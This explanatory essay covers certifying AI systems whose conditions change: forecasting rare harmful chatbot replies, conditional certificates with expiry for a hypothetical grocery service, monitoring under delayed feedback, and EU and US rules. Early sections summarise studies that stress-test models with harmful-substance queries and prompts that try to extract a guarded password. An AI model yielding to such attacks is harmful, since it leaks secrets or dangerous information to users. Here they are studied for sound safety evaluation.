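A chatbot that gives no harmful reply to a thousand test queries may still give one when it receives a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures. Their method uses the fact that a language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has produced only harmless replies may still have, say, a 1% probability of producing a harmful one.

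The team, mostly from the AI company Anthropic, proceeded as follows:

1. They estimated the probability $p$ of a bad reply for each test query.
2. They converted each probability into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$.
3. They took the ten highest scores and fitted a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. They extended the line to estimate the highest probability among a much larger number of queries.

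For example, suppose the probability $p$ of a bad reply is 0.1% for the riskiest of 100 queries and 1% for the riskiest of 1,000. This tenfold increase in queries reduces $-\log p$ by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the probability would be about 4.6% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

The team tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had evaluated. In one set of tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, and the team forecast how likely the riskiest query was to obtain harmful information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all evaluation and deployment sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method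 that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error across all settings was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. A developer can still learn from such a forecast that a failure is likely to appear at scale, which an ordinary test with no failures wouldn't show.

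The method covers more queries, but not more kinds of queries. Jones and colleagues drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source, and they say they didn't study changes in the distribution. They also note that attackers may adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the worst case for unseen queries in a similar setting. It starts with 309 harmful queries, each in 25 wordings, and randomly assigns 30% of the wordings to evaluation and the rest to deployment. Nearly every "unseen" query is therefore likely to be a rewording of one in the evaluation set.

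In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on a more varied set of real user prompts marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

An evaluation set may lack a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts are unusually effective attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts contains none of these about 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts contains at least one about 94% of the time. Fitting a line to the ordinary prompts gives no information about the attacks. When the researchers also evaluated only on the mildest kind of prompt and deployed on the others, the average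 squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

Two distributions can provably be very close by the usual measures, including KL divergence, and still differ by any amount in their worst cases once the deployment is large enough. A small shift in the requests could therefore make a forecast of the worst reply badly wrong while hardly changing the average loss.

The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its highest risks follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, even when the evaluation set contained only the mildest prompts. But the training used examples of the deployment prompts, which an assessor of future inputs doesn't have.

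### When full coverage is unnecessary

Testers don't need to simulate every future if many futures would cause the same failure. Floods, strikes and panic buying, for example, may all do so by emptying the shelves. According to NIST, if no failure involves more than $t$ factors, testing every combination of $t$ factors is in a sense equivalent to testing everything. However, these tests cover only the factors that testers have listed.

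The photograph experiment gives some support for shared causes. Combinations that had made other models fail revealed 80% of the vulnerable questions in each Qwen model, far more than pairwise testing did. About five times as many questions failed under two or more combinations as would have if failures were independent and equally likely for every question. But about 7% of the questions that passed 25 tests, chosen because they had made other models fail, still failed under some other combination. All the models also faced the same ten types of alteration, so the experiment doesn't show that an eleventh type would cause failures on the same questions.

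To rely on shared causes, an assessor needs a record of why similar systems failed, and tests on events that weren't used to find those causes. From the record, she can estimate the chance that the next incident will have a new cause by dividing the number of causes seen only once by the total number of incidents, which is called the Good–Turing estimate. If the grocery service had 40 incidents and six causes appeared only once, the estimate is 6/40, or 15%. This again assumes that incidents will keep arising as before. She could also repair the known causes, simulate an event that the developer had not considered, and check whether the repairs help.

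A developer might instead argue that the service doesn't have to handle unfamiliar requests correctly if it can recognise them and pass them to a person. Suppose 10% of requests are of a new kind, the service gets 4% of familiar ones wrong, and any answer it gives to a new request could be wrong. To keep its error rate below 5% of the answers it gives, it has to recognise at least 90.5% of the new requests. If it also passes on 5% of familiar requests by mistake, a person will have to handle more than 13% of all requests.

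Evidence that a detector can flag unfamiliar requests has to come from kinds of request it was not trained on. Pal and colleagues point out that many benchmarks for such detectors use hand-picked collections of unusual inputs, and that methods with a statistical guarantee depend on calibration examples that represent real use. The assessor could remove one product category at a time from the training data, retrain the detector and check whether it flags requests from the missing category.

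She would need many categories, because a thousand requests for the same unfamiliar sausage amount to little more than one test. If she withheld 30 categories and the detector flagged them all, she could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 90.5% of similar ones. That confidence applies to future products only if they are as easy to recognise as the withheld ones. The detector would also miss a change in standards, such as the objection to caged eggs.

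## Certificates with stated conditions, expiry and monitoring

An assessor who can't list every future can still limit her claim to the futures that her evidence covers. She can certify that a system meets a limit $L$ for a use $U$ while conditions $C$ hold, until a date $D$. For requests within that use, the claim is

$$R_t \le L \quad\text{for every } t\le D \text{ in which } C \text{ holds.}$$

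A conditional certificate is weaker than a promise that the system will keep working, but past evidence can support it. If February's evidence fits both a good future and a bad one, the assessor finds something that would differ between them, such as the share of requests for new products, and makes it a condition. In the bad future the condition fails, so the certificate lapses before it becomes false. The loss must stay within the limit whenever the conditions hold, and someone must be able to check them in time. "While the market remains normal" is useless as a condition because nobody could tell when it had failed.

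### A certificate for the grocery service

Suppose the assessor tests version 7 of the service on 10,000 past requests. It gets 2% of food requests wrong and 12% of requests for cleaning and paper goods. The latter make up 10% of requests, so the total error rate is 3%. With a limit of 5%, she has two percentage points to spare. She sets aside about 0.4 for sampling error and divides the other 1.6 among the changes she is willing to allow:

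| Condition | Error it may add | Sign that it has failed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and paper goods make up at most 13% of requests | 0.3 points | A higher share over any seven days | Customers choose their own replacements for these goods until the share falls |
| Products added since the test make up at most 0.3% of requests | 0.3 points | A higher share in the weekly count | The service suggests nothing for new products until the assessor has tested them |
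| At most 1% of requests have a right answer in the test that is now wrong | 1.0 point | Shoppers find suggested products missing, or a customer panel rejects suggestions that customers used to accept | The company suspends suggestions for the products concerned, and the assessor retests them against new answers |
| The company still runs version 7 | None | A new entry in the release log | The assessor reruns every test that the change could affect |

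The certificate would then read: "Version 7 gives a wrong suggestion for at most 5% of household requests in its present delivery areas, averaged over any week, while these four conditions hold, and until 30 June." The limit to present delivery areas matters. Experts told Brecker and colleagues that attempts to extend AI systems to new regions or settings often failed, and that developers had to withdraw the extended models.

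The third condition is the hardest to check. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether an AI system may operate, gives the usual calculation for a test with no failures. If a representative panel accepts all of 299 suggestions that earlier customers accepted, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such suggestions have become wrong. A few people will reject a suggestion for no lasting reason, so the assessor would need a larger panel.

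These conditions are strict. A week of spring cleaning might push the share of cleaning goods above the 13% cap. If the developer reduced the error rate on cleaning and paper goods, where the service is weak, from 12% to 7%, the assessor could raise the cap to about a quarter of all requests.

### How long a certificate should last

Certificates under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, last three years, with yearly checks, as long as the certified system doesn't change substantially. Brecker and colleagues argue against fixed periods for AI. A model that three years ago perfectly predicted how many bread rolls to bake is probably wrong today, even if nobody has touched it. They want assessors to set the period for each system and base it on continued observation of its inputs and surroundings. Their interviewees said the right period depends on how fast the inputs change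 and how much this affects the system, but the study gives no method for calculating it.

The grocery certificate shows how an assessor might do so. Its first condition caps the increase in the share of cleaning and paper goods at three percentage points, because each extra point adds 0.1 points of error and the allowance is 0.3. If past records suggest that this share grows by at most half a point a month, the condition should hold for six months. If she expects the second condition to last ten months and the third eight, she can justify a certificate of at most six months.

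The cost of failure matters most for sudden breaks, which no monthly rate captures. Let $K$ be the cost of a reassessment, $h$ the expected number of breaks a month, and $c$ the monthly cost of a failure that nobody has noticed. If reassessments are $T$ months apart and nothing else reveals a break, it goes unnoticed for $T/2$ months on average. The average monthly cost is then about

$$\frac{K}{T}+\frac{hcT}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2K}{hc}} .$$

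With a reassessment cost of \$20,000, one break every 50 months and a loss of \$100,000 a month, the best interval between reassessments is about four and a half months. If failure cost four times as much, the interval would halve. The assessor can only guess the break rate $h$ from a handful of past events, but because the formula takes a square root, a fourfold error in $h$ changes the interval by only a factor of two. Good monitoring allows a longer interval because it reveals some breaks sooner.

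Average harm is the wrong guide when one failure could kill someone. A service whose suggestions might contain an allergen has to check each one before making it, even if the service's certificate is recent.

Brecker and colleagues' argument counts against choosing a long validity period without examining the system, but a certificate still needs a final date. Conditions protect the buyer only against changes that the assessor thought of. A final date limits how long the buyer relies on the certificate after any other change.

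The same study questions whether a system that stays the same is safer than one that keeps learning. Regulators and companies often allow unchanging systems onto the market and keep self-learning ones out because they are harder to reassess. But an unchanging system can fail when conditions change, whereas a self-learning one may adapt. Instacart's recovery in 2020 depended on retraining with recent data. Continued learning also carries risks, such as bias. One researcher described an image recognition system that keeps learning to identify employees and gradually gets better at recognising white people than people of colour because it sees more of them. Interviewees said fear of such unwanted changes is a main reason organisations avoid retraining. An assessor could certify the update procedure along with the system, for example by requiring each new version to pass a fixed set of tests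 before release, though those tests would need updating too.

### Designs for keeping a certificate current

Dynamic certification, a proposal for autonomous systems such as delivery drones, makes the certificate a list of permitted uses, each paired with the contexts in which it is allowed. Developers test a system first in the laboratory and on mathematical models, then in real settings under close control, deliberately including hard ones, and finally in ordinary use with monitoring. Results at any stage can add a pair to the list, remove one or send the developers back to an earlier stage. The grocery service might start with dry goods in one city, then add fresh food, and later the weeks before Christmas. This gives the assessor evidence about each context before the service depends on it. A context that arrives without warning, such as panic buying, would not be on the list, and the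 service would have to recognise it in order to stop.

Audits of leading AI companies face faster changes in the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that parts of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose to match each check to the speed of what it examines:

- a deep assessment once or twice a year for slow-moving matters such as a company's management and safety culture;
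- a review after events such as a new release or a serious incident;
- continuous automated monitoring of the model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it.

Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers. After an important change, auditors would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had completed a review. Deciding which changes are important is difficult. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues report that there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI system should trigger recertification.

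Srivastava gives every piece of evidence its own review date, and optionally an expiry date, along with a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, a table determines what happens to the evidence:

| How much the evidence depends on the component | Very small change | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
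| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

A claim whose evidence becomes invalid returns to "unresolved", and permission to run the system can't outlast the evidence behind it. The developer therefore doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. The components Srivastava names are mostly parts of the system, such as its model, prompts, tools and data, so a change in customers' views would have to be caught by a separate trigger or the expiry date. The scheme also doesn't handle many very small changes that add up, and Srivastava suggests that each organisation set its own limit for them. Nobody has yet tested whether the scheme leads to better decisions, and the table's entries are illustrative defaults.

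Aviation has a stricter rule about the burden of proof. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for software tools that engineers use when certifying aircraft software. If the tool and its environment stay the same, the tool keeps its approval. If the tool changes, the applicant analyses the impact and renews whatever the change affects. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent to the old, or the approval lapses. A change matters if it affects the link between the tool's output and the purpose of certification, even if the change looks small.

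Under this rule, the grocery company would have to show after a price shock that its old test results still held, rather than customers having to prove that they didn't. That seems right, since the company has the data. But it is much harder to show that two populations of shoppers are equivalent than to show that two computer environments are. If the company had to rule out every relevant difference, its certificate would lapse almost at once, so the certificate needs to state measures and tolerances like those in the grocery table.

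### What monitoring adds when right answers are late

Once the service is in use, the inputs missing from the test begin to arrive. The company can count new products and cleaning goods the same day, but it may not learn which outputs were wrong until much later. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, studies a music streaming service whose model predicts which customers will fail to renew their subscriptions. The model makes each prediction seven days before a subscription expires, and the customer then has 30 days to renew, so the correct answer is known 37 days after the prediction.

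Until the answers for new cases are known, an engineer can estimate the model's performance from older cases. She can reweight those cases to match the new mix of customers, or use optimal transport to pair each new record with a similar old one and borrow its answer. Either method works only if she knows why the data changed. For example, if the records show less listening because customers really are listening less, more of them will probably leave. But the drop could also come from a broken link between databases that replaced their listening figures with zeros, in which case their risk of leaving hasn't changed.

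The researchers simulated both cases. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of the flagged customers really leave with how many of the leavers the model flags. The table gives the average error in the estimated score:

| What changed | Assuming the old score | Reweighting | Borrowing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
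| The recorded data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When both changed, each method did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. The team's own method first reproduces the data fault in the old cases, then reweights them using only fields that the fault did not affect. In the main experiments on this service, its accuracy estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 4 to 5 for ordinary reweighting and about 13 for assuming unchanged accuracy. Much of the gain therefore came from reweighting alone. The researchers inserted the faults themselves and supplied the method with their details, so real faults would probably be harder to handle.

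In a separate twelve-week simulation, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of customers who left had nearly doubled from the week before, and the team did not establish why.

This kind of monitoring can miss a change in customers' standards because the estimate reuses old judgments. When plant-based customers turned against pork sausages in the earlier example, their orders stayed the same, so reweighting would have nothing to correct and the estimate would miss the whole seven-point rise in errors. The grocery certificate includes a customer panel because only new judgments can reveal such a change. Even recorded rejections can understate errors, since some customers accept a poor suggestion to save time.

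Fresh judgments usually arrive after the harm has begun. If the service makes 10,000 suggestions a day, that rise in the error rate means 700 extra wrong suggestions daily. The company could act after about 700 extra errors if judgments took one day to arrive, but only after nearly 26,000 if they took 37 days. Rare failures can stay hidden even longer. A data scientist told Brecker and colleagues about a step counter meant to help detect illness. It worked well in tests but misread a patient whose rare disease affected how the person moved, and the developers first suspected a faulty device. Monitoring can protect the next patient only after the first has received a wrong result.

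### What EU and US rules require

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment and credit checks but not for grocery suggestions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones these rules, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems move from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices move to 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

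Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. In principle, this covers changes outside the system, but the article sets no numerical limit and lists no future conditions to test.

The rules on reassessment mostly concern changes to the system. A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. New habits among users don't trigger a new assessment by themselves, because they don't change the system. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets certificates from outside assessors run for up to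 four or five years, depending on the type of system, which is longer than the three years that Brecker and colleagues criticise.

The EU AI Act accounts for changes outside an AI system mainly through monitoring. Article 72, reproduced in the European Union's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can judge whether it still complies. The 2026 amendment still requires a monitoring plan, and the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. Providers no longer have to follow that template, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

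The starting date for monitoring is less clear. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the Digital Policy Alert regulation tracker, lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. If that is right, a provider must already monitor compliance with requirements that won't apply to it until 2028.

According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems meant for public authorities. A private employer's recruitment model from 2026 could therefore remain outside the high-risk rules for years while the job market changed.

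In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses predetermined change control plans for medical devices that contain AI. As Zietsman describes them, the manufacturer defines in advance which changes the algorithm may undergo and which performance specifications would trigger a new submission. These plans also focus on the product, but they can help with changes outside it. If a plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, the manufacturer can respond to a hospital's new equipment without restarting the approval process. The plan alone does not reveal that the equipment has changed. Zietsman contrasts these plans with IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems in industry, which requires a safety argument to remain valid throughout a system's life and sets triggers for rechecking it when the operating context changes.

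### Costs and the objection to permanent testing

Reassessing a system whenever its certificate expires can be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic outside audit of a leading AI developer costs \$300,000 to \$600,000, a deeper one \$1 million or more, and one with continuous access several million dollars a year. A grocery service should cost much less to assess. But if each reassessment did cost \$300,000, the interval given by the formula above would be 17 months, although the first condition might fail after six. Experts also told Brecker and colleagues that monitoring tools were too expensive for some uses of AI to remain profitable, though those interviews date from 2022.

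Some AI systems have nobody to renew an expiring certificate, so it would lapse. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tried to certify an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. The program no longer had an active development team, so they relied on its documents and a few helpful replies from its former developers. They used a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which gave the assessment a clear structure but was cumbersome and slow to use.

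A developer might object that if certificates expire, the company has to keep testing the service anyway, so the certificate adds only paperwork. Srivastava replies that evidence needs review only when its period ends or something it depends on changes, so continuous assurance doesn't mean constantly rerunning every test. Brecker and colleagues' interviewees were less optimistic, saying that assessors often have to re-examine the whole system after each round of learning because new training data can affect any part of its behaviour.

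Both can be right because they describe different changes. When customers buy more cleaning goods, version 7 is still the same program, and the assessor can reuse the error rate she measured for each group. When the company retrains the model, she can no longer assume that any of those rates hold. Partial retesting therefore saves the most work when the world changes but the system doesn't. A self-learning system may cope better with changes in the world but need more retesting to stay certified.

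Unlike private monitoring, the certificate also gives a buyer limits and consequences that the company accepted before it saw the results. Those consequences need a workable fallback. Grocery customers can choose their own replacements for a week, but a hospital that has reorganised its work around a diagnostic model may harm patients more by switching it off than by running it uncertified for a month. The hospital would then have a strong reason to keep using the model after the certificate expired.
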